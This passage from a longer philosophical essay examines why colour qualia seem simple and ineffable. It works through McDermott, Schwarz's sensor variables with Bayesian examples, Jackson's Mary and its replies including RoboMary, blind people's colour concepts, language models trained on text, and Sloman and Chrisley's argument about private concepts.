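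Suppose a learner judges that a car is grey and then realises that it is dark blue. She can replace grey with dark blue in the record. But each colour in the record is a *locked* term, which she can replace or compare only as a whole. She cannot change just the balance of yellow and blue within it.

In one of McDermott's examples, two purple surfaces have green values of 0.35 and 0.30, so their red values are 0.65 and 0.70. A person who looks at both can say which is redder without consciously reading and comparing two numbers, and she cannot report the value "0.70". McDermott claims that the brain uses a small set of numbers that introspection cannot reach, though he doesn't insist that it uses these particular three dimensions.

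We also can't inspect how we perceive length, since we can see that one stick is longer than another without being aware of measuring them. Yet few people find length mysterious. It seems absurd to ask what it is about a tree's height that lets us tell it apart from a toothpick's length, but when we ask the same question about red and green, there seems to be an answer that we can't put into words.

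McDermott thinks the difference comes from what people can do with lengths. We can compare the length of a stick with the height of a person or the distance to a building, and we can turn objects round or walk among them. But each dimension of colour has its own scale, and we cannot rotate lightness into redness or walk from red to green.

According to McDermott, people fill the gap with qualia. We suppose that red has an intrinsic felt quality, and that we tell red from green by inspecting it. McDermott replies that neural machinery we cannot inspect distinguishes the colors, and that appealing to a felt quality only restates what needs explaining, since it amounts to saying that red looks different from green because it has whatever makes it red.

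McDermott's earlier, simpler view appears in *A Computational Theory of Consciousness*, which imagines a robot searching a burning building for a baby. The computer that runs the building asks why the robot is taking a particular corridor, and the robot answers that there is less fire in it. When the computer asks why the robot does not want to be destroyed, the robot has no further reason to give. "Because I was designed that way" would state a cause, not a reason, and the robot might not know it. The robot's dislike of heat is similar. When its sensors detect extreme heat, it classifies this as a state to escape from, and no other belief supports the classification.

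In this early work McDermott speculated that any intelligent system would have to have qualia, because qualia are the places where its explanations of perception stop. By 2014 he doubted this, because explanations, though they have to stop, could stop at the locked term. A robot could report that one surface looks redder than another without adding that it knew this from an inner quality of redness. He now thought that a robot's builders could make it believe in such a quality only by copying a flaw in human thinking that serves no purpose.

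McDermott's later view is more convincing. The fact that reasons run out explains why there is a last answer, but not why people are dissatisfied with it. He gives the example that people can tell left from right without feeling that each direction has a special quality that lets them do so. He was not fully satisfied with this example, because direction is closely related to length. But the controller in the six-unit machine supports the same point, since it uses six labels that it cannot analyse and has no theory about them.

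### One signal, a stick and a snake

So far, the reporting process has lacked information it could have received. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz adds an argument about what a learner has to put into its model of the world to use its senses well. He starts from the fact that a sensory signal has many possible causes. An oddly shaped stick in the grass can produce the same activity in the eye as a snake, and a white surface under red light can produce the same activity as a red surface under white light.

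The best conclusion therefore depends on what the learner already believes. In Schwarz's example, someone has left a snake-like stick in a patch of grass and comes back to check whether it is still there. When she sees a snake-like shape, she should conclude that it is the stick. Someone who comes across the same shape in grass where snakes are common should draw a different conclusion. Bayes' theorem gives the size of the change. If $E_1$, $E_2$ and so on are the possible states of the world and $S$ is the signal, then

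$$P(E_i \mid S) = \frac{P(S \mid E_i)\,P(E_i)}{\sum_j P(S \mid E_j)\,P(E_j)}$$

Schwarz gives no figures for this case, so the ones below are illustrative. In this example, a stick and a snake each have a 90 per cent chance of producing the signal, and grass with neither has a 1 in 1,000 chance.

| What is in the grass | Chance of the signal | Owner of the stick: before | Owner of the stick: after | Stranger: before | Stranger: after |
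|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stick | 0.9 | 95% | 99% | 5% | 20% |
| Snake | 0.9 | 1% | 1% | 20% | 80% |
| Neither | 0.001 | 4% | under 0.01% | 75% | 0.3% |

For the owner, the three products in the formula are 0.855, 0.009 and 0.00004, and the first is 99 per cent of their total, 0.86404. For the stranger, the products are 0.045, 0.18 and 0.00075, and the snake's product, 0.18, is about 80 per cent of the total.

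A rule that linked the signal directly to a conclusion, such as "when this signal arrives, be 80 per cent sure of a snake", would work for the stranger but badly mislead the owner. A better learner stores how likely the signal is under each state of the world and combines this with its current beliefs.

### Why the signal needs a place in the model

If the learner kept these likelihoods in a fixed table outside its model of the world, it could not revise them, as Schwarz (2018) notes in *Imaginary Foundations*. If it moved to a place where the sticks were unusually straight, it would still expect them to look like snakes. To learn from such surprises, it needs opinions about which signals arrive in which circumstances, and it must be able to revise those opinions like any others.

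It also needs to keep track of the signals it has already received. Schwarz describes a robot that looks at a tablecloth in a dim room. The robot first gives red, green and blue a probability of one third each. It then receives a signal that has a probability of 1/4 if the cloth is green and 1/8 if the cloth is red or blue, so the probability of green rises to 1/2. The robot looks again from the same position and receives the same signal.

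If the robot has kept only its beliefs about the cloth, it treats the second look as new evidence and applies the formula again. The probability of green rises to 2/3, then to 4/5 after a third look, and to 99.8 per cent after ten. But the robot has learned almost nothing since the first look. If it has also kept a record of the first signal, it can expect the same signal again whatever colour the cloth is, and its probability for green stays close to 1/2.

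According to Schwarz, the usual solution in artificial intelligence is to add one or more *sensor variables* to the learner's model of the world to represent the signals themselves. Each signal sets these variables to a particular value, whatever the rest of the model contains. The learner then treats that value as certain and adjusts everything else in the model to fit.

For the owner of the stick, the extended model contains six possibilities before she looks:

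| What is in the grass | Signal arrives | Signal does not arrive |
|---|---|---|
| Stick | 0.855 | 0.095 |
| Snake | 0.009 | 0.001 |
| Neither | 0.00004 | 0.03996 |

When the signal arrives, she can discard the right-hand column and scale up the left-hand one until its entries add to 1, which gives the same 99 per cent as before. She is now certain of the sensor variable's value but still slightly unsure about the grass.

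### From an extra variable to an apparent extra fact

The sensor variable is *logically independent* of what is in the grass, meaning that no combination of their values is contradictory. Every cell in the table has a nonzero probability, even the one where the signal arrives and there is neither a stick nor a snake. Statistically, though, the two are strongly dependent, since the signal is 900 times as likely when there is a snake as when there is neither.

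Sensor variables are also logically independent of the signal's physical description. Schwarz supposes that a certain signal involves the release of glutamate, a chemical that neurons use to communicate. A learner might receive this signal, become certain of the matching value, and still have no idea whether its neurons are releasing glutamate, because its model doesn't need that information. In *Imaginary Foundations*, Schwarz points out that the values could be bare tags such as "A", "B" and "C". If engineers replaced a robot's light receptors with ones that used different chemistry, its database could stay the same as long as they also changed the wiring so that each kind of signal still produced the same tag.

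Suppose this learner begins to think about its own perception. Whenever it looks at something, it becomes completely certain of one thing, which it can describe only by its tag, while its beliefs about the outside world remain open to doubt. It cannot deduce this thing from its beliefs about objects or its own nervous system. Schwarz argues that such a learner would naturally conclude that experience reveals a special kind of non-physical fact, even if it lived in an entirely physical world.

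He adds that the learner may use the same tags for objects. To save time, it could represent a tomato as having a colour defined only by its link to a particular range of sensor values. The supposed extra quality would then seem to belong to the tomato's surface as well as to the experience of seeing it.

The weakest step is the last one, from logical independence to an apparently non-physical fact. A thermometer's reading is logically independent of the room's temperature, since thermometers can be wrong, but nobody thinks thermometer readings are non-physical. We can describe a reading in the same terms as the rest of the room, such as the height of a column of liquid. The learner's model contains no such description of a sensor variable. So Schwarz's argument requires the tags to be bare as well as logically independent, and Drescher's comparison with gensyms also relies on this bareness.

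A reader of Schwarz's blog post of the same title (2019) raised a related objection. The statement that there is a chair in the room does not mean the same as any statement about wood and screws, yet physical facts can make it true. Reports of experience might be true in the same way. Schwarz replied that if physical facts make a statement true, the statement should in principle be deducible from them. Such a deduction seems possible for chairs but fails for a tag, since no amount of information about chemistry implies "A" rather than "B". He admitted that his reply relied on very controversial assumptions.

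### Whether the variables have to be independent

Schwarz accepts that a sufficiently detailed model could do without the extra variables. Suppose the six-unit machine had a variable for the voltage on every wire. When unit 4 responded to a reading, the machine could set "wire 4 is live" to true. It would then be certain of an ordinary physical fact, and there would seem to be no further fact to account for.

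Schwarz answers that this method would be very inefficient, and that our distant ancestors could not have used it because they had no way to represent their own nerve cells in such detail. His second point is especially strong for a learner that starts with unlabelled signals. It has to use its signals before it has any concept of a wire or a nerve, so at first it can't describe them in those terms and has only bare tags for them. Once it has learned about wires, it could in principle replace the tags with descriptions, but it would gain little because the tags already work.

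Independence is therefore easy to build into a learner and likely to be there, but it isn't necessary. Whether human brains have it is an empirical question. Schwarz cites evidence that the nervous system approximates this kind of probabilistic reasoning, but he also says that his model does not imply any particular mechanism. Nobody has yet found a sensor variable in a brain, and Schwarz infers such variables from what a good design would need.

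In *Imaginary Foundations*, Schwarz imagines that everyone's experience runs two hours late, so that people eat breakfast while having the experience of being asleep. This seems bizarre, in a way that different laws of physics would not, but not contradictory. Schwarz attributes the lack of contradiction to the sensor variables' logical independence from the world. He attributes the bizarreness to their statistical links with it, since a learner's senses would be useless unless it started out with firm expectations about which signals go with which circumstances. Likewise, the table allows the snake-like signal from empty grass but gives it a probability of only 0.00004.

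### A learner that knew its own wiring

If ignorance causes the puzzle, a full explanation of the machine should resolve it. Suppose the six-unit machine's controller acquires a full model of the machine, including the classifier, its weights and how it compares them with each reading. At first this does not help, because nothing in the model identifies the label the controller is currently receiving. But the engineer could give the controller a monitor that displays which unit is responding. After "unit 4" had arrived a hundred times while the monitor showed the unit with weights (0.9, 0.2, 0.1), the controller could be confident that the label and the unit go together.

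The learner could now answer the question that Chalmers's system could not. If the engineer asked how it knew that this was unit 4, it could explain that a circuit had compared three readings with some stored weights. It would then have some idea how it identified the unit, although this knowledge would be indirect, like a patient's knowledge of her own liver, and it would still receive the label without any parts.

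The controller might then ask why this circuit goes with the label "unit 4" rather than "unit 2". The engineer could reply that the choice was arbitrary, since any label would have worked as long as the machine used it consistently. For the controller, this seems to be a complete answer. Many people feel that a similar answer about red would leave something out, and Chalmers expects a reflective machine to feel this too. He imagines one that knows its processes are "just electronic circuits" and still wonders how this explains its experience.

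McDermott uses the Kanizsa illusion to suggest why belief in qualia might persist even after people learn how it arises. In the illusion, three black discs with wedges cut out make people see a white triangle that isn't there. They still see it after learning how the illusion works, because the visual system does not use what they have learned. He thinks that belief in qualia is similarly hard to give up, and that even a convinced sceptic relies on it in everyday life.

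Schwarz separates what a learner's model contains from what the learner concludes about the world. A learner that suspects its model has an extra dimension for handling sensory input can refuse to believe that the world has one, but it cannot remove the dimension from its model. In the blog post he says that giving a probability of zero to every proposition about it would break the learner's system for updating its beliefs. If every entry in the signal's column of the stick and snake table were zero, the denominator in Bayes' formula would be zero when the signal arrived, and the learner could not draw any conclusion from it.

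Knowing the wiring should therefore remove the puzzle about *how* the learner knows, and it gives the learner a good reason to distrust the appearance of an extra fact. But the appearance would remain unless the wiring itself changed, for example by adding the extra cable from the sensor's channels to the controller.

### What trained ears and palates find

People can sometimes make such a change by practice. The philosopher Daniel Dennett, in *Why do qualia seem so simple and ineffable?*, observes that music lovers and wine enthusiasts learn to pick out separate elements in sounds and tastes that once seemed to have no parts. He concludes that qualia seem simple because of something like limited resolution. If our eyes were as bad at locating things as our noses are, he says, a passing bird would make the whole sky briefly "go all birdish" instead of appearing in one part of it, and we would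 find this quality impossible to describe.

Dennett gives a partial explanation of why the brain's view of itself has low resolution. One reason is convenience. A computer's desktop shows its user folders and icons and hides the details of how the machine works, and he thinks the brain does something similar for itself. He also suggests that the brain's subsystems need a common language, because a pattern of activity may be meaningful in one part of the brain but not in another.

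The trained listeners weaken Locke's argument that red has no parts because he could not find any. A beginner may be just as sure that a chord is a single sound, yet the chord has structure, and with practice the beginner can learn to hear some of it. So a failure to find parts reflects the listener's present abilities and is only weak evidence about the representation.

But training does not eliminate simple representations. Suppose a beginner has a separate label for each chord of three different notes drawn from a set of twelve. She needs 220 labels, and she can't hear parts in any of the chords. After training, she hears each chord as a combination of notes, so she needs only twelve labels and can define any of the 220 chords for another listener who knows the notes. However, she still can't explain what a single note sounds like in other terms. She might learn to hear overtones within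 the note, but then she would have the same problem with the overtones.

It is also unclear whether practice gives the listener access to details that her ears were already supplying to another part of her brain, or creates new, finer distinctions, as the classifier did when it added unit 7. Only the first would support the view that the parts were present in her representation from the start. Dennett's examples don't show which happens, and none of them involves anyone who has learned to find parts in pure red.

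Another of his examples does not depend on training. Each note of the scale has its own character, but most listeners could not explain what makes *do* sound different from *re* and *mi*. Dennett credits the music researcher David Huron with showing that these characters are highly structured properties of how the brain represents the notes. Huron discovered this by studying listeners rather than by listening harder, which is how Drescher would expect the hidden parts of a sensation to be found. Someone could accept Huron's whole explanation and still hear *do* as a single quality with no parts.

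## Whether a complete description can stand in for having the representation

In 1982 the philosopher Frank Jackson described someone who knows the whole explanation of an experience but has never had the experience. He concluded that a complete physical account of the world would leave something out.

### Mary's room

In Jackson's thought experiment, Mary is a brilliant scientist who has to study the world from a black and white room, through a black and white television monitor. She specialises in the neurophysiology of vision, and Jackson supposes that she acquires all the physical information about what happens when people see ripe tomatoes or the sky. He thinks it obvious that she will learn something about what seeing is like for people when she leaves the room. If so, her earlier knowledge was incomplete, even though she had all the physical information.

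"Physical" has a broad sense here. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Qualia* article on the knowledge argument explains, it covers the receptors and neurons, their causal links to behaviour, and even the results of psychological experiments, as long as nobody needs words for felt qualities to state them. In simplified form, the article sets out the argument like this:

1. Before her release, Mary has complete physical knowledge about human colour vision.
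2. Therefore, she knows all the physical facts about it.
3. There is some knowledge about human colour vision that she does not have before her release.
4. Therefore, there are some facts about it that she does not know.
5. Therefore, some facts about human colour vision are not physical.

The last step follows from 2 and 4, so a critic has to reject premise 1, premise 3, or one of the two inferences drawn from them. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Knowledge Argument Against Physicalism* lists nine controversial assumptions, including that Mary could learn the complete physical truth in her room.

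In a survey by Gregory, Hendrickx and Turner (2022), 82 per cent of respondents shared Jackson's intuition that Mary in the room would not know what it is like to see red. But none of them had complete physical knowledge of colour vision. The philosopher Daniel Stoljar argues that this matters because we may not know the facts from which Mary could work out what seeing red is like. The nearest real case is Knut Nordby, a vision scientist who saw no colours, but his knowledge was also incomplete.

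When Mary sees the sky, she also makes two kinds of progress at once, acquiring a representation of its colour and pairing it with the one described in her textbooks. The philosopher Martine Nida-Rümelin separates these with a character called Marianna, who leaves the black and white room for one that contains abstract paintings and arbitrarily coloured furniture, but no bananas or landscapes. Marianna now has the colour representations, but if someone shows her a red, a blue, a green and a yellow slide, she can still wonder which of them matches the look of a cloudless sky to other people, and she might guess red.

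Her textbooks could help with the pairing, because they describe the brain activity that a blue sky produces. By scanning her own brain as she looks at the slides, she could identify the blue one without going outside. The second kind of progress therefore needs only knowledge and a measurement. Any problem for a complete description lies in the first kind, which is getting the representation.

### What Mary might gain

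David Lewis and Laurence Nemirow deny that Mary gains any knowledge of facts, so they reject premise 3 in the sense the argument requires. In their view, knowing what red is like means being able to recognise, remember and imagine it. A description need not give her these abilities, just as a book about bicycles need not teach its reader to ride one.

Michael Tye, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article *Qualia*, objects that people know what an exact shade looks like while they stare at it, even though they lack these abilities. Suppose Mary looks at a rose whose colour is "red-17". If someone later shows her red-17 and red-18, she cannot reliably say which one she saw before, and she cannot imagine red-17 either. Earl Conee argues that someone can also have the ability to imagine a colour without knowing what it looks like. His example is a woman who is very good at visualising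 intermediate shades and hears that cherry red, which she has never seen, is midway between two reds she has seen. She can imagine cherry red, much as Hume's man could supply his missing shade, but she does not know what it looks like until she does so.

These cases are a serious problem for Lewis's list of abilities. Red-17 is less of a problem for Bence Nanay's weaker version, on which Mary gains only the ability to tell one type of experience from another, because she can do that while both shades are in front of her.

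Conee himself thinks Mary gains *acquaintance*, a third kind of knowledge besides knowing facts and having skills. Someone could know every fact about a city without having been there. Similarly, on his view, Mary already knew every fact about the quality of red experiences, which is a physical property of the brain, and on her release she comes to know that quality in the most direct way possible, by experiencing it. Defenders of Jackson reply that experiencing it lets her learn a further fact, that a given experience has *this* quality. Brie Gertler adds that physicalists need to explain why having an experience is the most direct way to know it.

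Most physicalists who answer Jackson accept premise 3 and reject the step from 3 to 4. They say Mary gains a new concept of something she already knew about, and with it new knowledge of an old fact. The encyclopedia illustrates this with John, who has forgotten that he is John. He knows that John is in Amsterdam but believes that he himself is in Venice. When he finds out where he is, he gains knowledge, although many philosophers would say he already knew the fact about John's location. The concepts Mary supposedly gains are called *phenomenal concepts*, and on most accounts a person can have one only after having the experience.

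The difficulty is in saying how the new concept gets hold of its object. A person can fail to realise that the morning star is the evening star because each name picks out Venus by a different property, its appearance in the morning or in the evening. If Mary's new concept picks out a brain state by some property that her old concept did not use, that property looks suspiciously non-physical. Brian Loar answered that no such property is involved, because the brain state triggers the concept directly. (Chalmers has a more general argument against replies of this kind.)

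Those who give these replies disagree with Jackson about whether what Mary lacked was a *fact*, but they could all agree with him that even a complete description had not given her the representation.

### RoboMary

Daniel Dennett thinks the usual intuition about Mary is wrong. He imagines her captors trying to trick her by showing her a blue banana as her first coloured object. Dennett says she would not be fooled, because she knows in complete detail how blue and yellow things affect people. But even if he is right, Mary has to see the banana before she can recognise its colour, so a defender of Jackson can say that seeing it gave her something new, to which she then applied her old knowledge.

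In Dennett's robot version of the Mary thought experiment, RoboMary is a standard "Mark 19" robot, except that her cameras are black and white. The rest of her hardware can handle colour. She learns everything about how Mark 19 robots process colour, works out what state her own system would enter if she saw something red, and puts herself into that state. She then seems to have the same representation of red as a robot with colour cameras, even though no red light has reached her own.

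In *What RoboDennett still doesn't know* (2005), Michael Beaton argues that Dennett's reasoning is flawed. He says the flaw depends on whether Dennett is right that there is "no fact of the matter" about what subjective experience consists in, and is not simply a confusion between two senses of "know". Howard Robinson had earlier objected that Dennett ignores the difference between knowing how one would react to red and knowing what red is like. Dennett replied that nobody had yet explained what that difference is.

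Even if Dennett is right about experience, a narrower problem remains. Suppose two robots have the same complete knowledge, but the second cannot write to the part of its memory that holds colour states. Only the first can put itself into the missing state. Since they know the same things, this difference must come from the first robot's access to its own memory. RoboMary changes her own memory, much as the engineer changed the third six-unit machine by typing in three weights to give it a unit for red.

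The second robot could still run a detailed simulation of the first. This would be like the engineer sorting readings by hand with unit 4's weights, and equally open to dispute. RoboMary is a counterexample to the claim that nobody could get from a description to the representation. But she uses the description as instructions for building the representation, and once she has built it, the description no longer has to stand in for it.

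### A model mind that cannot say what it learned

The *Seeing Red* posts, published on the online forum LessWrong in 2011, approach Mary by building a simple mind that would react as she does. In their version, Mary has faulty retinas until an operation repairs them. The posts first consider when people find an experience hard to put into words. If Mary had never counted past 100 and then counted 113 sheep, nobody would expect her to exclaim, "Oh, so that's what 113 looks like!" She would not exclaim over how pineapple moves through her intestine either. Counting is conscious, and digestion is mostly unconscious. Seeing colour has a conscious result, but mostly unconscious processes produce it.

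The model mind, called Martha, is a network of simple parts, or nodes, with connections of varying strength. Some nodes link to her language system, and these make up her conscious part. Most of her visual system lies outside it. Martha also has a learning detector, which becomes active when her conscious part rearranges itself on a large scale. It traces the changes back to the most basic new node or connection and produces the thought "I just learned X". This helps her notice news worth passing on. Suppose Martha now reads everything about colour and then sees it for the first time:

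| Event | Conscious part | Visual part | What the detector finds |
|---|---|---|---|
| She reads that ripe tomatoes are red | New connection between "tomato" and "red" | No change | The new connection |
| She reads how her visual nodes will respond to red | New connections in her model of herself | No change | The new connections |
| She sees red | Many existing connections shift | Many new connections | A large change with no source it can reach |

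In the last case, the detector keeps searching the conscious part for a cause that is elsewhere. Martha reports that she has learned something about red but cannot say what it is. She could have predicted this reaction, but her earlier reading cannot prevent it, because describing new connections in her visual system does not create them, just as drawing a bridge on a map of California does not build one.

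The model explains the *report* of surprise from parts that anyone could program. It assumes that the visual part cannot be read and that a detector searches only the conscious part. No experiment in the posts shows that people have such a detector, and the posts do not claim that Martha closely resembles a human mind. Calling her report a false alarm is also too strong, because her visual system really has changed and she can now pick out red things by sight. She would also remember the moment, and could say that seeing red is "like that".

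The posts conclude that Jackson's argument is invalid, because it would apply equally to Martha, who is physical by design. A defender of Jackson can answer that Martha only *says* she has learned something, whereas Mary really has. But if the felt quality of red has no effect on what Mary says, as *Seeing Red* points out in a note, her "Oh!" is no evidence of that quality. The defender would then need some other reason to accept premise 3, though readers' own conviction that Mary learns something could come from a detector like Martha's.

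One reader of *Seeing Red* asked why only experience has to happen inside us before we can fully understand it, when a botanist can understand photosynthesis without photosynthesising. In the model, photosynthesis in a distant leaf would never disturb the nodes connected to Martha's speech. This explains why people *feel* that something was missing with colour but not with leaves, though it does not show that nothing was missing.

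### Why a sensory concept may need a sense

Martha's designer closed her visual part to reading. Two pairs of philosophers offer reasons why a mind might be arranged this way.

Aydede and Güzeldere, in *Cognitive Architecture, Concepts, and Introspection*, start from Fred Dretske's theory of information. When someone sees a red apple on a table, her sensory representation carries very specific information about its shape, texture and shades. This information implies more general facts, such as that the object is an apple or that it is red, and forming a concept means extracting one of these facts and dropping the rest of the information. The concept of an apple can come from widely different experiences, but the concept of red stays much closer to the experiences it comes from, and it carries information about red surfaces *by* carrying information about the experience of red. A person can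 therefore use the same mental structure to think about the apple's color or, when she turns her attention inward, about her own experience.

Aydede and Güzeldere can answer the common complaint that physicalists invented phenomenal concepts just to escape Jackson's argument. On their account, phenomenal concepts follow from a general theory of how concepts form. Someone who has never had an experience has no source from which to extract the phenomenal concept of it.

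Fazekas and Jakab, in *Sensory Representation and Cognitive Architecture*, think the explanation lies instead in the peculiarity of the sensory representations underlying concepts of experience. They hold that the concepts themselves are ordinary. Some sensory representations are *atoms*, which, like "unit 4" or Drescher's gensyms, have no parts that the system using them treats as representations.

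Fazekas and Jakab follow Fodor in treating a concept as a symbol with a file attached. The file has one slot for a typical appearance and another for general knowledge, and people explain a concept by reporting what is in its file. They also argue that thinking of a tomato can call up the experience of red only in someone in whom red surfaces can produce it, so neither can produce it in a person who sees no colour at all. This suggests that Mary has a file with an enormous amount of general knowledge and an empty slot for the appearance.

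Both accounts give a good reason why reading does not normally supply the representation, but neither by itself explains why Mary is surprised. When unit 7 appeared, the controller of the six-unit machine received a label it had never had before and simply started using it. To be surprised, a system also needs something that registers that the label is new, as Martha's detector does. Fazekas and Jakab themselves say that atoms are only part of the explanation.

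RoboMary gets the sensory state without the light, so a concept of this kind needs that state, and the senses are only the usual way to produce it.

### Colour words without colour vision

Derek Ball and Michael Tye have argued that Mary already has the concept of red while still in her room, because people can possess a concept by relying on others who use the word, as someone may talk about elms without being able to recognise one. Torin Alter replies that borrowing a concept in this way is different from mastering it. Researchers can test how much this borrowing provides, because people blind from birth learn colour words from the people around them.

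According to *Consensus Paper*, a review of research on abstract concepts, many blind people can tell that red is closer to orange than to green, know that colours form a circle, and can infer what causes things to have the colours they do. Locke's blind man did much worse when he compared scarlet to the sound of a trumpet, but Locke was asking him what scarlet *is*, not how colours relate to each other and to things.

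Knowledge of particular colours varies more with the kind of object. *Adjectives improve color perception in visually impaired people through multisensory stimulation* summarises evidence that blind and sighted people's understanding of colour overlaps more for natural kinds such as bananas, and for objects whose colour has a function, such as stop signs, than for other manufactured objects. One would expect this if the knowledge came through language, since people have reasons to mention that stop signs are red but fewer reasons to discuss the colours of things that could be any colour.

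*Haptic Compensation in Blind People's Conceptual Representations* describes two experiments that found clearer gaps. Connolly and colleagues asked people to name the colours of fruits and vegetables, and then to sort fruits and vegetables into groups. All but a few of the blind participants named the colours very accurately, but they did not use colour when sorting. Kim and colleagues asked blind and sighted people about the colour, size, height, shape and texture of animals. The two groups' answers were similar overall, and both judged elephants and rhinos larger than bears and cows, but only the sighted group judged bears larger than cows.

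The two gaps have different causes. One sentence would be enough to tell someone that bears are larger than cows, so the blind participants had probably just not come across that detail. In the fruit experiment, most of them knew the relevant facts but did not use them to group things. They had learned the colour of a strawberry from words, but colour did not have the same role for them as it has for people who see strawberries.

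Other researchers stress the similarities. *Towards Strong Inference in Research on Embodiment* describes the conceptual knowledge of people born blind as strongly resembling that of sighted people, even for objects and events that most people learn about by sight. Feelings about colours also seem to depend little on current colour vision. *Colour-emotion associations in individuals with red-green colour blindness* found that people born with red-green colour blindness linked colours to emotions much as people with full colour vision did, whether they saw colour words or patches of colour. This is weaker evidence than the studies of blindness, because people with red-green colour blindness see some colours.

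### Models that learn from text

People born blind still have touch, hearing and a body, and they live among people who see. A language model trained only on text has none of these, so it is a purer test of what words alone can convey.

An invented example shows how word order and word choice can contain the order of the colours. Suppose a program counts how often three colour words appear near four other words:

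| Word | Near "sunset" | Near "rust" | Near "grass" | Near "sea" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 8 | 6 | 1 | 0 |
| Orange | 7 | 7 | 0 | 1 |
| Green | 0 | 1 | 9 | 4 |

If we treat each row as a point, red is at a distance of 2 from orange and 13 from green. The program can therefore calculate, without a light sensor, that red is more similar to orange than to green. Language models learn by predicting text and do not keep a table like this, but the same regularities are available to them. *The Grounding Gap* (2026) cites Abdou and colleagues (2021), who found that models recover some of the structure of perceived colour from text alone.

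Suppose someone connects the program to the six-unit machine's sensor, which sends the reading (0.9, 0.2, 0.1). The table does not link that reading to any word. The program could use a text about colour codes to identify these values as red, but only if it also had information about which number came from which channel. It has no such information for a raw signal.

*Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?* (2023) compared models trained on language alone, or on language and images, with human knowledge of concepts. The language-only models did well on emotion, salience and how easily people can picture what a word names, but they did worse on the senses and movement, where they had "impoverished sensorimotor knowledge". A model can evidently learn that people find a rose easy to picture without having any picture of one. The study also suggests that partial access to the senses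 might be enough for human-like concepts, and that adding more sensory input may not steadily improve the match with human knowledge.

Xu and colleagues published the final version of the same study in 2025. According to *The Grounding Gap*, they compared models with the Glasgow and Lancaster norms, two large sets of people's ratings of words. The models agreed strongly with people on the dimensions that do not involve sensing or moving, and less well on those that do. But *The Grounding Gap* also cites Trott (2024), in which models approximated people's sensory and motor ratings.

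*The Grounding Gap* used a more open task. It repeated two experiments in which people list the properties that a word brings to mind, but with 21 language models. Earlier research had found that people mention sensations, feelings and social situations even for abstract nouns. The models differed from people by a large and consistent margin in how they tied abstract concepts to such experience, although the researchers found features related to it inside Google's Gemma models.

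This is surprising given the 2023 result that emotion depends little on the senses. The difference may come from the tasks. In a rating task, the model is given the dimension to score, whereas in a listing task it has to bring up the dimension itself. If so, the models resemble the blind participants who could say what colour a fruit was but did not sort by colour.

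## Whether two learners' private concepts can be compared

A person born blind can agree with a sighted friend that red is closer to orange than to green, so agreement about how colours relate does not show that two people have the same concept of red. A similar doubt arises even for learners that share a sense. The engineer can pair the six-unit machine's "unit 4" with a second machine's "unit 2" because a red lamp produces both, but one can still ask whether these are the same concept. Aaron Sloman and Ron Chrisley argued in 2003 that, for some concepts, this question makes no sense.

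### Concepts a system makes for its own states

Chrisley and Sloman (2016), in *Functionalism, revisionism, and qualia*, restate the argument almost word for word and explain its limits. They start from a virtual machine, such as a running word processor, whose states a programmer can describe without mentioning voltages. They propose that qualia are properties of such states.

An outsider can describe such states with concepts taken from a theory of how the system is built, as the engineer does when she defines unit 4 by its weights. The system may also develop concepts of its own while it runs. The controller's label "unit 4" is roughly like this, except that it sorts readings from outside. The concepts in Sloman and Chrisley's argument sort the system's own internal states, which it detects through internal monitors. The argument has five steps:

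1. A system uses a self-organising process to form concepts for its internal states. Neither outside objects nor a theory of the system's workings help to define them.
2. Each concept has meaning for the system only through its relations to the others in the set, and the set comes from the system's own history.
3. The system applies these concepts through its internal monitors, which cannot classify another system's states.
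4. Therefore, it makes no sense to apply one system's concept to another system's states.
5. Therefore, it is incoherent to ask whether two systems share such a concept, even if they have the same design and the same history.

Ordinary colour words escape the argument because they also refer to surfaces that everyone can look at.

Chrisley and Sloman hold that only certain ways of thinking about a learner's internal states are private. The states themselves are public, so an engineer with good debugging tools could compare them across two machines. They also allow learner A to wonder whether learner B has an experience under a concept that is related to B as A's own concept is related to A. But in their view, A cannot sensibly ask whether B has experiences of A's private type.

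Asking whether two learners' private concepts are the same has been compared to asking whether two locations are the same when they are given in frames of reference that are moving relative to each other. Suppose a cup stands on a table for 20 seconds in a train travelling at 30 metres per second. The cup stays in the same place relative to the train but moves 600 metres relative to the track. Whether it is in the same place has a definite answer only once someone chooses a frame. The comparison therefore suggests that the question about private concepts is incomplete but could be completed.

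Chrisley and Sloman also consider the philosopher Pete Mandik's criticism of a similar view. Mandik imagines that Mary, the colour scientist, has a colleague called Cheri who is her exact double in body and experience. He thinks each could know what it is like to be the other, since being two people should not in itself make their experiences differ. Chrisley and Sloman reply that, in one sense, even perfect doubles lack this knowledge. This conclusion is hard to accept, and whether we should accept it depends on why a concept should belong to only one learner.

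### Within reach

Chrisley and Sloman say that these private concepts are *causally indexical*, a term they take from the philosopher John Campbell. "Within reach" is an everyday example. If an adult judges that a jar on a shelf is within reach and a toddler judges that it is not, both can be right, because the judgement depends on what the person making it can do. The judgement can also lead directly to stretching out a hand, without the person having to measure the shelf or think about the length of their arm.

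In *Objects and Objectivity*, Campbell (1994) describes a similar kind of thinking in rats. A rat swims in a pool of cloudy liquid until it finds a platform hidden under the surface. According to one model, it records how far the platform is from each landmark around the pool. On later swims, it heads towards any landmark that is further away than it was from the platform, and away from any that is closer. The distances matter to the rat only because they guide its swimming. Campbell contrasts this with detached thought, such as a diary of what happened in a place, which people can understand even if it has no bearing on what they do next.

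Replying in *Thoughts about Objects, Places and Times*, Brewer (1994) suggests that the difference may lie in how a creature uses a representation, not in the representation itself. His example is a mental map of Oxford, which he uses both to work out which of several walkers will arrive first and to find his own way home past a supermarket. If he is right, a learner might apply a concept only to itself even though the concept's content could apply to others.

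The jar example is a more direct problem for Sloman and Chrisley. "Within reach" depends on who is judging, but people often compare reaches. A parent storing bleach asks whether the shelf is within the toddler's reach. The question makes sense because a thing is always within *someone's* reach, so the concept can be applied to different people. A concept can therefore be causally indexical and still allow comparison. To rule out comparison, Sloman and Chrisley have to rely on their third step, that one system's monitors cannot classify another's states.

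The engineer could try to avoid this step by connecting the second machine's classifier to the first machine's controller, in place of the original classifier. The classifier has six output wires and the controller has six inputs, so she has to decide which wire goes where. If she connects wire 2 to input 4, the red lamp produces "unit 4" and the wheels stop, as before. If she connects a wire for green light to input 4, they stop for green. The controller works with either arrangement, and she can't tell from the label it receives whether she chose well.

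Sloman and Chrisley are right that connecting two systems would not show that their labels were already the same, because the engineer has to match the labels when she connects the wires. But her choice need not be arbitrary, since she can find out which wires respond to the same light.

### A diary with nothing to check it against

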